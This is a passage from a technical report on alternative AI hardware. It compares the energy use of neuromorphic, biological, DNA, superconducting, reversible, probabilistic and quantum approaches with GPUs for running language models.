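Here w<sub>1</sub> is the weight of the first input, and s<sub>1</sub>(t) is 1 if that input spikes and 0 if it doesn't. When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends its own spike and subtracts the threshold from V. In many designs V also shrinks a little at every step, as the voltage of a real cell does.

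Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and two inputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.3:

| Step | Inputs that spike | V after adding | Output | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |
| 2 | Both | 1.5 | Spike | 0.5 |
| 3 | Neither | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| 4 | Second | 0.8 | None | 0.8 |
| 5 | First | 1.4 | Spike | 0.4 |

The unit spikes in two of the five steps, which can stand for the number 2/5. Because every input is 0 or 1, the chip never has to multiply, and it can skip any input that doesn't spike. But it has to spread each calculation over several steps.

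### Why spikes save energy only when they are rare

An ordinary network can do the same work with short whole numbers. Five time steps allow six different spike counts, from 0 to 5, and a single 3-bit number can represent all of them. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, use this equivalence to compare the two kinds of network. Leaving out small overheads, the spiking network uses less energy for arithmetic only if:

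T × r < k × a

T is the number of time steps, and r is the average share of steps in which an input spikes. The share of inputs that are not zero in the ordinary network is a, and k is the energy of a MAC divided by that of an addition. With five steps and a spike rate of 10%, the spiking network does 0.5 additions per connection. If 20% of its inputs are not zero, the ordinary network does 0.2 MACs per connection. The spiking network then uses less energy only if a MAC takes more than 2.5 times as much energy as an addition.

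Moving data makes it harder for a spiking network to save energy, because the chip may have to read a weight again for every spike, and it sends each spike as a separate message with its own address. Yan and colleagues assume that these messages use 3 picojoules per bit, compared with 0.25 for a steady stream of data. For five steps, 4-bit weights and 4,096 inputs per unit, they calculate that inputs must spike in fewer than 5.7% of steps for the spiking network to use less energy.

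Yan and colleagues also recorded how active an image-recognition network was in 12 configurations and entered the results into their model. The spiking version used less energy in only one case, by 1.3%. In the others it used 3% to 127% more. *STEP* (2025) reports a similar result for transformers: the spiking version had a small advantage in computation but used more energy once memory access was included. Both results come from energy models, and Yan and colleagues' result applies to networks that represent numbers by counting spikes. Networks that use the timing of a single spike instead could need fewer spikes.

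### Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has about 120 cores, each with its own memory and up to 8,192 artificial neurons. Its spikes can carry numbers of up to 32 bits, so it can also run fairly ordinary neural networks and skip calculations on zeros. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips, in 2024. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. Patel and Singh report that a Chinese machine, Darwin Monkey, has more than two billion neurons.

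Loihi 2 does well on some small tasks. In *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025) used it to fit geometric models to data with many false measurements, a common step in computer vision. The chip used 15% of the energy a standard CPU needed for equal accuracy, though a CPU is not the usual competitor in AI.

SpiNNaker2, from the universities of Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software, plus circuits for matrix multiplication. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues report in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 spiking neurons. On ordinary 8-bit networks it reaches up to 2.7 TOPS/W, about the same as the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100 when no weights are skipped. The largest planned machine described in *SpiNNaker2* (2024) has 5 million cores,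 or about 33,000 chips.

*Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) reports a hand-gesture recognition test in which batch size determined whether SpiNNaker2 or an Nvidia A100 used less energy. The two chips were equally accurate. With one recording at a time, SpiNNaker2 used 0.023 joules per recording and the A100 used 0.067. With six at a time, SpiNNaker2 still used 0.023 joules per recording, but the A100 used only 0.011.

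### Language models on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The weights are all −1, 0 or +1 times a common factor, so the chips mostly add and subtract. The model replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, so it needs no growing key-value cache.

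The table compares it with other systems on texts of 8,000 tokens, with one user at a time. The Jetson is a small Nvidia GPU for robots and other devices.

| System and model | Generating, tokens per second | Generating, millijoules per token | Reading a prompt, tokens per second | Reading a prompt, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
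| H100, same model | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |
| H100, transformer of the same size | 21.3 | 6,800 | 55,400 | 4.3 |
| Jetson, transformer with 500 million weights | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as the H100 running the same model and used about 24 times less energy. But the H100 was almost idle. At 16 bits per weight, the transformer occupies 0.74 gigabytes. The H100's memory could deliver that about 4,500 times a second, yet the GPU produced only 21 tokens a second. Overhead presumably took up most of the remaining time, as it did in the ACCEL comparison.

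The model was also weak. Run on a GPU, it averaged 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests, while random guessing would score about 33% and the Jetson's transformer scored 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues had not yet put the model's first and last layers on the chips, and the last layer would need seven more chips. At 31 chips for 370 million weights, a 70-billion-weight model would need about 5,900 chips, or five machines the size of Hala Point.

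Loihi 2's advantage in this test owed little to sparse activity and probably more to keeping the weights next to the processors. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, found that zeros in the model's inputs would let a chip skip only about 10% of its multiply-accumulate operations. They then trained the model to turn small values into exact zeros, which raised that share to 80% but lowered average accuracy on their tests from 41.9% to 39.7%.

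They calculate that the sparser model would generate text 5.4 times as fast on Loihi 2, with 5.4 times less energy per token, but they did not run it there. Their most striking figure, 37 times the speed of a Jetson, is for reading a 500-token prompt. At 8,000 tokens, where the Jetson is more efficient, the projected advantage is sixfold. A GPU would gain much less from these zeros because its arithmetic units work in lockstep and it reads memory in continuous blocks.

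Language models that communicate only by spikes are at an earlier stage. *NeuronSpark* (2026) describes one with 1.1 billion weights. The model produced one token about every 12 seconds on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for each task.

### NorthPole

IBM built a spiking chip, TrueNorth, in 2014, but its successor, NorthPole, sends no spikes. NorthPole keeps only the other brain-inspired feature, which is placing memory beside computation. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, which GlobalFoundries makes with a 12-nanometre process. The cores exchange ordinary numbers, usually of 2, 4 or 8 bits. All the weights stay on the chip, so it needs no HBM.

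In the largest measured test, 84 NorthPole cards in six servers ran IBM's Granite model, which has 8 billion weights. Each of 28 users received a token every 2.8 milliseconds, for a total of about 10,300 tokens per second. The servers drew 10 kilowatts, so each token took about one joule. They draw about 3.7 kilowatts of this even when idle. With 4-bit weights, the model was as accurate as the 16-bit original, but only after IBM fine-tuned it for two weeks on eight H100s.

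NorthPole's speed requires more space, because a model's weights and key-value cache must both fit on the chips. Doubling the maximum length of a conversation from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens therefore halves the number of users to 14. DeBole and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 440 cards in two racks, although its weights at 4 bits would fit into one 80-gigabyte H100. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 2,600 chips for the weights alone.

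NorthPole is still the best evidence that a brain-inspired chip can run a useful language model. It is also a digital CMOS chip whose advantage comes from on-chip memory, much like the chips from Groq and Cerebras.

### The case for building larger neuromorphic systems

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a perspective published in Nature in January 2025, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues argue that the field is ready to move from small demonstrations to large systems. They treat sparsity as a key design feature, and they call for better shared software and closer cooperation between universities and industry. Energy use in such a system would depend on how much of the network is active, so even a very large network could use little energy. Scholze and colleagues add that AI models are moving in this direction, and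 give mixture-of-experts models as an example.

The main objection is that GPUs do better on dense networks, which have few zeros to skip, and that most successful models are dense or nearly so. Mixture-of-experts models are only a partial exception because they skip whole blocks of weights, which GPUs can also do. Spiking networks are also hard to train and program, as Katti and colleagues point out.

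Supporters can reply with the hardware-lottery argument that dense models won partly because they suited GPUs. To show that this matters, someone would have to train a large model with irregular sparsity that performs as well as a dense one for the same cost. Nobody has done so yet. When Richter and colleagues introduced sparsity into a model with 2.7 billion weights, its average score fell from 50.6% to 48.5%.

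### Living neurons on electrodes

Some researchers use real neurons instead of imitating them. They turn human skin or blood cells into stem cells, grow neurons from these and place them on a grid of electrodes. A small current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire. The same electrodes can also detect the voltage changes when neurons fire on their own. Researchers encode an input by choosing which electrodes to pulse and how often, and read the output by counting how many times neurons fire in different areas.

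In the best-known experiment, DishBrain, Kagan and colleagues (2022) at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to the video game Pong. The position and frequency of electrical pulses sent to the culture indicated where the ball was, and activity in two other areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and four seconds of random noise after a miss. The experiment tested a theory that neurons adjust their activity to make their surroundings more predictable.

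Rallies became longer within 20-minute sessions, while cultures without this feedback did not improve. But the average rally lasted only a hit or two, and the cultures seemed to start from scratch in each session. The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected in the same journal, Neuron, that the results did not justify calling the cells sentient or intelligent. Their criticism is mainly about these words, but the short rallies and lack of lasting memory also limit what the experiment means for computing.

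Cortical Labs sells the CL1 for about $35,000. The company says the device holds around 800,000 human neurons on 59 electrodes and keeps them alive for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to organoids, small balls of about 10,000 neurons that each have eight electrodes and live for around 100 days. Both companies mainly serve researchers who want to study neurons, test drugs or experiment with biological computing.

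Nobody can set the connections between living neurons to chosen values, or copy them to a new culture before the old one dies. These are bigger obstacles to running a language model than the number of cells. If each neuron had 1,000 connections, about 90 CL1s would have as many connections as a 70-billion-weight model has weights.

The data rate is even more limiting. If each of the CL1's 59 electrodes could carry 1,000 bits per second, loading 140 gigabytes of weights through one device would take about 220 days, longer than the cells live. A single stack of the newest HBM delivers data almost 300 million times as fast.

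Cultured neurons don't match the brain's efficiency either, because they need pumps, heating and electronics. Cortical Labs says a rack of 30 CL1s draws up to about 1,000 watts. Per neuron, that is well over 100,000 times as much as a human brain uses.

### Computing with DNA

A DNA strand is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, A, C, G and T. A binds to T and C binds to G, so two strands with matching sequences stick together. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used this to solve a small routing problem, finding a route along one-way flights that visited each of seven cities exactly once.

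Adleman gave each city a DNA sequence of 20 units. The strand for a flight combined the second half of the departure city's sequence with the first half of the arrival city's. Other strands, which matched the city sequences, held consecutive flights together so that an enzyme could join them. When he mixed trillions of copies of these strands, they formed many different routes at once within seconds.

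Finding the correct route took much longer. Adleman copied only the strands with the correct first and last city, selected those that were seven cities long, and then checked for each city in turn by extracting the strands that contained it. The whole procedure took about seven days. It also scales badly, because the number of possible routes grows very rapidly with the number of cities. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that a problem with 200 cities would need DNA weighing more than the Earth.

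Later researchers built neural networks from DNA. These networks use strand displacement, in which an incoming strand binds to the exposed end of one strand in a pair and pushes the other off. The released strand can then trigger the next reaction. The concentrations of different strands represent inputs and weights. Qian, Winfree and Bruck (2011) built a network of four artificial neurons from 112 strands, which took about eight hours to produce an answer. In 2018, Cherry and Qian used a DNA network to recognise simplified 100-pixel handwritten digits, and in 2025 they described one that learned from examples in the test tube.

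The reactions in such networks take minutes to hours, which is too slow for frontier AI. Adleman's method gained speed by testing many routes in parallel, but a language model works largely in sequence. Each layer depends on the result of the one before, and each new token on the previous ones. If a model with 80 layers took one minute per layer, a single token would take 80 minutes and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 55 days. Molecular networks are more promising for tasks inside a test tube or living cell, such as detecting a pattern of molecules that indicates a disease.

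DNA is more likely to be used to store digital data than to compute with it, because long delays are acceptable in an archive that people rarely read. Erlich and Zielinski (2017) stored data at a density of 215 million gigabytes per gram, so the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would fit into less than a millionth of a gram. Writing the weights would be expensive, since making the DNA for 2 megabytes cost about $7,000 in that study. To run the model, someone would also have to copy the weights back into electronic memory.

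## Can superconducting, reversible or probabilistic hardware cut energy below today's transistors?

Transistors use far more energy than the laws of physics require. Superconducting circuits avoid most of the energy loss that ordinary chips incur when charging their wires. Reversible circuits avoid erasing information, and probabilistic circuits use the random noise that digital chips spend energy suppressing. Engineers have built small examples of each, but most of the large savings they report are projections.

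### Landauer's limit and the floor for CMOS

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (about 300 kelvin), the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Nvidia advertises 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its B200 at 1,000 watts. This works out to 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, about 150 million times Landauer's limit for one bit.

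An ordinary chip can close only part of this gap, because each operation involves many bits and because a transistor needs extra energy to hold its state reliably. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* assumes at least 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit per switch, and 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation. Each switch must also charge a wire. Combining these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way.

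| | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 1 |
| 4-bit operation at the estimated CMOS floor | 2.1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 74,000 |
| 16-bit operation at the estimated CMOS floor | 3.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1.2 million |
| 16-bit operation on a B200 (advertised) | 4.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 150 million |
| 16-bit operation on an H100 (advertised) | 7.1 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 250 million |

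A chip at the floor would be about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100 and 130 times as efficient as the B200. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, GPUs will reach the floor about 16 years after the H100's 2022 release. Rival hardware will therefore probably have to compete with improving GPUs until the late 2030s. The estimate covers only digital chips that erase information as they compute and almost never make errors, so it does not limit the technologies in this section.

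### Superconducting logic and its cooling bill

Superconducting logic uses the Josephson junction, the switch that IBM stopped developing in 1983. A ring of superconducting wire can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of the flux quantum, 2.07 × 10<sup>−15</sup> volt-seconds. When the current through a junction in the ring exceeds a critical value, one flux quantum passes through the junction and produces a voltage pulse of about a millivolt lasting two trillionths of a second. In a common design, a pulse within a clock cycle means 1 and no pulse means 0.

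The energy per switch is roughly the critical current times the flux quantum, or 0.2 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule) at a current of 0.1 milliamperes. But the circuit has to stay at about 4 kelvin, and even an ideal refrigerator needs (300 − 4) / 4 = 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat. Large real refrigerators need several hundred, and small ones need thousands. The table assumes 400 for a large one and takes its range for CMOS from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

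| Switch | Attojoules |
|---|---|
| Josephson junction, without cooling | 0.2 |
| Josephson junction, ideal refrigerator | 16 |
| Josephson junction, large real refrigerator | 83 |
| CMOS gate | 100 to 100,000 |

Excluding the energy used for cooling, the junction uses 500 times less energy than the most efficient CMOS gate in this range. Including the energy used by a real refrigerator, it is only slightly better. Cooling doesn't reduce the total energy required by Landauer's limit either. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but removing the heat takes another 74 times that lower amount, which brings the total back to the room-temperature value.

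Superconductors have a larger potential advantage in moving data. An ordinary chip uses about 0.6 picojoules to send a bit across the chip, mostly to charge the wire, whereas a superconducting wire can carry a pulse with almost no loss.

The Belgian research centre imec has developed some of the most detailed superconducting designs. *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023) describes a way to make niobium titanium nitride circuits with 400 million junctions per square centimetre. An H100 has about 25 times as many transistors as that in the same area. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024) projects large gains in training and running language models, but nobody has built the complete system it describes.

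Superconducting circuits are hard to make dense, partly because many of them need inductors, which are loops of wire that are difficult to shrink. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes a design without inductors that could be a hundred times denser.

Snowcap Compute, a start-up whose founders include two former leaders of imec's programme, raised $23 million in 2025. It planned to produce a first basic chip at the end of 2026, so its claim that its chips would deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even including cooling, is still a forecast.

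Memory is an even harder problem than logic. Pravda.ru's *В 1000 раз меньше энергии*, a Russian news report, says the density of superconducting memory stayed under one megabit per square centimetre for decades. It describes a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that reaches 2.6 megabits by storing current in extremely thin wires. At that density, storing the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-weight model would take about 43 square metres of memory.

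A superconducting computer would therefore probably keep most of its data in ordinary DRAM, perhaps at 77 kelvin, where an ideal refrigerator needs only about three joules of work to remove each joule of heat. It would still have to fetch weights from that DRAM, so it would save little energy in single-user decode.

A result from October 2026 shows how early this work is. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit made from a single whirlpool of superconducting current. Flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows, and the claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a millionfold before counting cooling. A refrigerator that uses 400 joules to remove each joule of heat would reduce that advantage to about 2,500-fold. These figures are for one bit and exclude the other circuits a full memory needs.

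The other result comes from Great Sky, a start-up whose chips combine superconducting circuits with communication by light. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that its chip ran three small tasks for fusion research, such as forecasting disruptions in the hot gas inside a reactor, and kept up with a million recorded samples per second. The chip ran a working neural network, but its speed does not establish an energy saving. The result also does not test the start-up's much bolder claim, reported in Jones's *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (2026), that it can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models on GPUs.

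### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information. An AND gate does this because it outputs 0 for three of its four pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. For example, it can take inputs A and B and output A, along with a second bit that is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. If both outputs are 1, A must have been 1 and B must have been 0.

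A longer calculation produces many intermediate results, and erasing them would undo the energy savings. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values. This takes about twice as many steps, plus memory for the intermediate results.

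Reversible gates save energy only if the circuit also recovers the electrical energy it uses. An ordinary gate connects a wire to a fixed voltage V, which wastes ½CV<sup>2</sup> as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt). If the circuit instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t, the loss is approximately:

(RC / t) × CV<sup>2</sup>

R is the resistance through which the charge flows, and the formula holds when t is much longer than R times C. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is 0.05 CV<sup>2</sup>, a tenth of the ordinary amount. Making t ten times longer cuts the loss to a hundredth of the ordinary amount. Engineers call this slow charging adiabatic. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) argues that only reversible computation on adiabatic circuits can get below Landauer's limit, and that known physics sets no other minimum on its energy use.

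In practice, transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, so running the circuit too slowly wastes energy. The circuit also needs a resonator, which works like an electrical pendulum, to take back the charge and supply it for the next cycle, but the resonator loses some energy too.

Slower chips also raise hardware costs, because a chip that runs ten times more slowly needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, even a chip that used no electricity would cost more overall if a buyer needed over 10% more of them. Reversible chips make more financial sense where a data centre can't get enough power from the grid, because saving energy then allows it to run more hardware.

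Vaire Computing, a start-up with British and American offices, is trying to turn reversible logic into a product. In 2025 it reported measurements from Ice River, a 22-nanometre CMOS test chip with a built-in resonator. By recovering charge, the chip reduced energy use by a factor of about 1.8 when driving a set of capacitors and about 1.4 in a circuit that adds numbers. Supporters of reversible computing hope for much larger gains, by factors in the thousands. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), an article in the German technology magazine t3n, describes a Vaire component as promising but adds that more demonstrators must follow.

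Even a complete reversible processor would not make DRAM cheaper to read, so it too would save little energy in single-user decode.

### How p-bits compute with noise

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that fluctuates randomly between two values, here +1 and −1. Its input determines how often it takes each value:

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2I</sup>)

The input I is a fixed bias plus the sum of the neighbouring p-bits' values, each multiplied by a connection weight. Suppose a p-bit has no bias and two neighbours with weights of 0.5. If both neighbours are +1, I is 1 and the p-bit has an 88% chance of being +1. If one is +1 and the other is −1, I is 0 and the chance is 50%. If both are −1, I is −1 and the chance is 12%.

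Repeatedly updating connected p-bits this way is called Gibbs sampling. Over time, the network visits each combination of values with a probability determined by its weights. To use such a network for AI, developers adjust the weights until the likely combinations resemble the training data, such as the pixels of real pictures. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced this kind of model, the Boltzmann machine, in 1985.

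The randomness can come from several sources, including tiny magnetic devices whose direction flips at random. Live Science's *Tapping into new 'probabilistic computing' paradigm* describes p-bits that Japanese and American researchers made with these devices. A small digital circuit sets how often each p-bit is 1, which avoids the large, power-hungry digital-to-analog converters in most earlier designs. The team worked with TSMC and presented the p-bits in December 2025. Probabilistic computers are also getting larger. UCSB's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine too large to fit on a single chip.

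Stochastic computing, an older way to use random bits, represents a number by the share of 1s in a stream, so 0.6 becomes a stream in which 60% of the bits are 1. One AND gate can multiply two independent streams because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.5, that happens 30% of the time. The gate needs about six transistors, compared with about 300 for a conventional 4-bit multiplier. But random errors shrink slowly as the streams get longer. Getting the typical error in this example below 1/256 takes about 14,000 bits, and each further bit of precision takes four times as many.

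### Which AI models can use random hardware?

Boltzmann machines work poorly on varied data. A network trained on pictures of both dogs and aeroplanes has to pass through unlikely combinations to get from one to the other, and these act as a barrier. The chance of crossing the barrier in one step is about 1 in 22,000 if its height is 10, in the units used for such models, and about 1 in 485 million if its height is 20. A better model usually has higher barriers, so it needs more time and energy for each new picture.

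Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, avoid this by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that they suit noisy hardware because they already use randomness. However, as *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) explains, a diffusion model combines random sampling with a neural network whose calculations are not random. Speeding up the sampling alone saves little if the network accounts for most of the computation. Language models offer even less scope for savings, since an ordinary transformer uses randomness only to choose the next token, after billions of deterministic operations.

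The American start-up Extropic tries to do the whole computation with p-bits. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) replace the neural network with a chain of two to eight Boltzmann machines that each remove some of the noise. Because each machine makes only a modest change, its energy barriers stay low. Most of the machines have 4,900 p-bits, usually with 12 connections each, and update them about 1,000 times per denoising step.

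No such chip has been built, but Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that one would match the picture quality of the most efficient GPU method they tested while using about 10,000 times less energy. If GPUs improved by 55% a year for five years, the advantage would still be about 1,100-fold. The team simulated the model on GPUs and calculated the chip's energy use from a physical model. They built and measured only the random-number circuit. The task, generating small pictures of clothing with only black and white pixels, was also very easy by current standards.

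*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) simulates a circuit in which a random core of 4,096 units uses about 111 nanojoules per image. A small neural network then has to turn the core's output into a picture. Running that network on an in-memory chip raises the total to 5.9 microjoules, 53 times what the core uses. Running it on a GPU raises the total to the millijoule range, thousands of times what the core uses. The paper still finds a large saving over most GPU methods, but the core accounts for almost none of the remaining energy use.

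### Thermodynamic chips

Some designs use continuous voltages instead of p-bits. Developers often call these chips thermodynamic because heat makes the voltages fluctuate. In the simplest case, a circuit works like a spring that noise keeps shaking. Doubling the spring's stiffness halves the variance of its position (the average squared distance from rest), so measuring the variance amounts to dividing by the stiffness. A set of connected circuits can invert a matrix in the same way.

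Normal Computing, another American start-up, demonstrated this in a 2025 paper in Nature Communications. Its prototype had eight connected circuits on a board, enough to invert an 8-by-8 matrix. The company has since made a chip, CN101, for generating images and video. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds part of the work, reports that the chip produced data in its first test in August 2025. ARIA gives a thousandfold energy saving as a target for Normal's future chips, but says it is still unclear whether useful signals will survive as the systems grow.

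News reports sometimes make thermodynamic computing sound more advanced than it is. Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks* says scientists have built a computer that generates images from noise. The underlying work, Stephen Whitelam's *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), demonstrated the method in a digital simulation. A follow-up, *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing* (2026), trained a simulated computer on three pictures, one each of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

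*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) calculates a theoretical energy saving of about 10 million times for a full-size image model and concludes that "the remaining work is engineering". That conclusion is very optimistic, because the largest open questions are about how such hardware behaves at scale. But physical prototypes are making progress. In October 2026, *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* reported a machine whose units take continuous values and whose probabilities users can program.

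### Extropic's Z1 and language models

Extropic's next chip, Z1, is the field's most ambitious product. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it has 269,568 p-bits, draws less than one watt and updates its p-bits more than 50 million times per second. The company has finished the design for manufacture and plans to give early users access in 2027, along with a cluster of a billion p-bits. A 70-billion-weight language model has about 320,000 times as many weights as Z1 has adjustable connection values (215,904). In July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, which is evidence of official interest but not of performance.

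Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) applies the Z1 chip to models that resemble transformers. Each output connects to only four inputs, the weights have 4 bits, and a simpler operation replaces ordinary attention. Groups of p-bits represent numbers by their average value, so higher precision requires many more samples, as in stochastic computing. Rewirable chips (FPGAs) do the calculations that Z1 can't.

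Extropic projects that this combination would generate text with more than 100 times the energy efficiency of an H100. That figure was not measured on Z1, and it is much smaller than the 10,000-fold figure for simple pictures.

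## What could quantum computers do for AI, and to the security of AI chips?

Quantum computers are unlikely to replace GPUs, because neural networks process huge amounts of ordinary data, which quantum computers load and read out slowly. They could matter more for chip governance by breaking the digital signatures that AI chips use to prove their identity. No existing quantum computer can do this, but researchers have sharply lowered their estimates of how large a machine it would take.

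### Qubits and error correction

Like the p-bits described above, a qubit gives 0 or 1 when someone reads it. Until then, two numbers called amplitudes describe its state, and the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, mean a 36% chance of 0 and a 64% chance of 1. An amplitude can also be negative, so two paths to the same result can cancel out. Quantum algorithms use this cancellation to make wrong answers unlikely.

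A group of n qubits has 2<sup>n</sup> amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits, and a single operation can change all of them. But reading the qubits returns only one string and destroys the rest of the information.

Estimates usually assume that physical qubits, which are single quantum devices, make about one error per 1,000 operations. Attacks on encryption need millions or billions of reliable operations, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit that makes far fewer errors.

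An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so quantum error correction instead links the qubits and repeatedly checks whether neighbours match, without reading their values. An ordinary computer uses the mismatches to work out which qubits went wrong. The computer has to find both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude.

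The best-studied method, the surface code, arranges the qubits in a square grid. If the grid is d qubits wide, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to:

(p / p<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(d + 1) / 2</sup>

Here p is the physical error rate and p<sub>th</sub> is a threshold of about 1%. At p = 0.1%, making the grid two qubits wider cuts logical errors about tenfold. Above the threshold, a wider grid makes them more common. Google's Willow chip operated below the threshold in 2024. Its logical error rate roughly halved when Google widened the grid from three to five qubits, and again from five to seven.

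Error correction also slows the computer down. The most demanding common step is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) assume that a superconducting machine takes about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, mostly because the control electronics must process one measurement before choosing the next operation. That is about 67,000 gates per second, while Nvidia advertises roughly 34 billion times as many 16-bit operations per second for its B200.

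### The best machines and company roadmaps

According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of quantum threats to cryptocurrencies, the largest quantum computers had about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in mid-2026. Quantinuum had demonstrated 48 logical qubits on its Helios machine, and a team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra had demonstrated up to 96. These logical qubits are much less reliable than long calculations require.

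Some laboratories can hold more qubits than they can compute with. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms with beams of light but did not compute with them. The largest error-corrected experiments with atoms used up to about 500.

IBM expects to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant computer, in 2029. IBM's 2025 roadmap lists Starling with 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, followed in 2033 or later by a successor with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations. IonQ's roadmap from the same year was much more ambitious, with a target of two million physical qubits by 2030. IonQ's newest machine is the Superion 256.

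The American defence research agency DARPA is checking such plans through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The programme asks whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs. Companies describe a concept in Stage A, produce a development plan in Stage B and have government experts test their hardware in Stage C. DARPA listed these active participants on 8 October 2026:

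| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| A | Google, Quandela |
| B | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

A company's stage is a poor guide to how good its hardware is, since Google, which made Willow, is still in Stage A. DARPA judges it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

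### Loading data and reading out results

Much of the hope for quantum machine learning goes back to an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves certain systems of N equations in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of N. Twelve qubits have 4,096 amplitudes, so they can represent a list of 4,096 numbers. Many machine-learning methods consist mainly of calculations on such lists.

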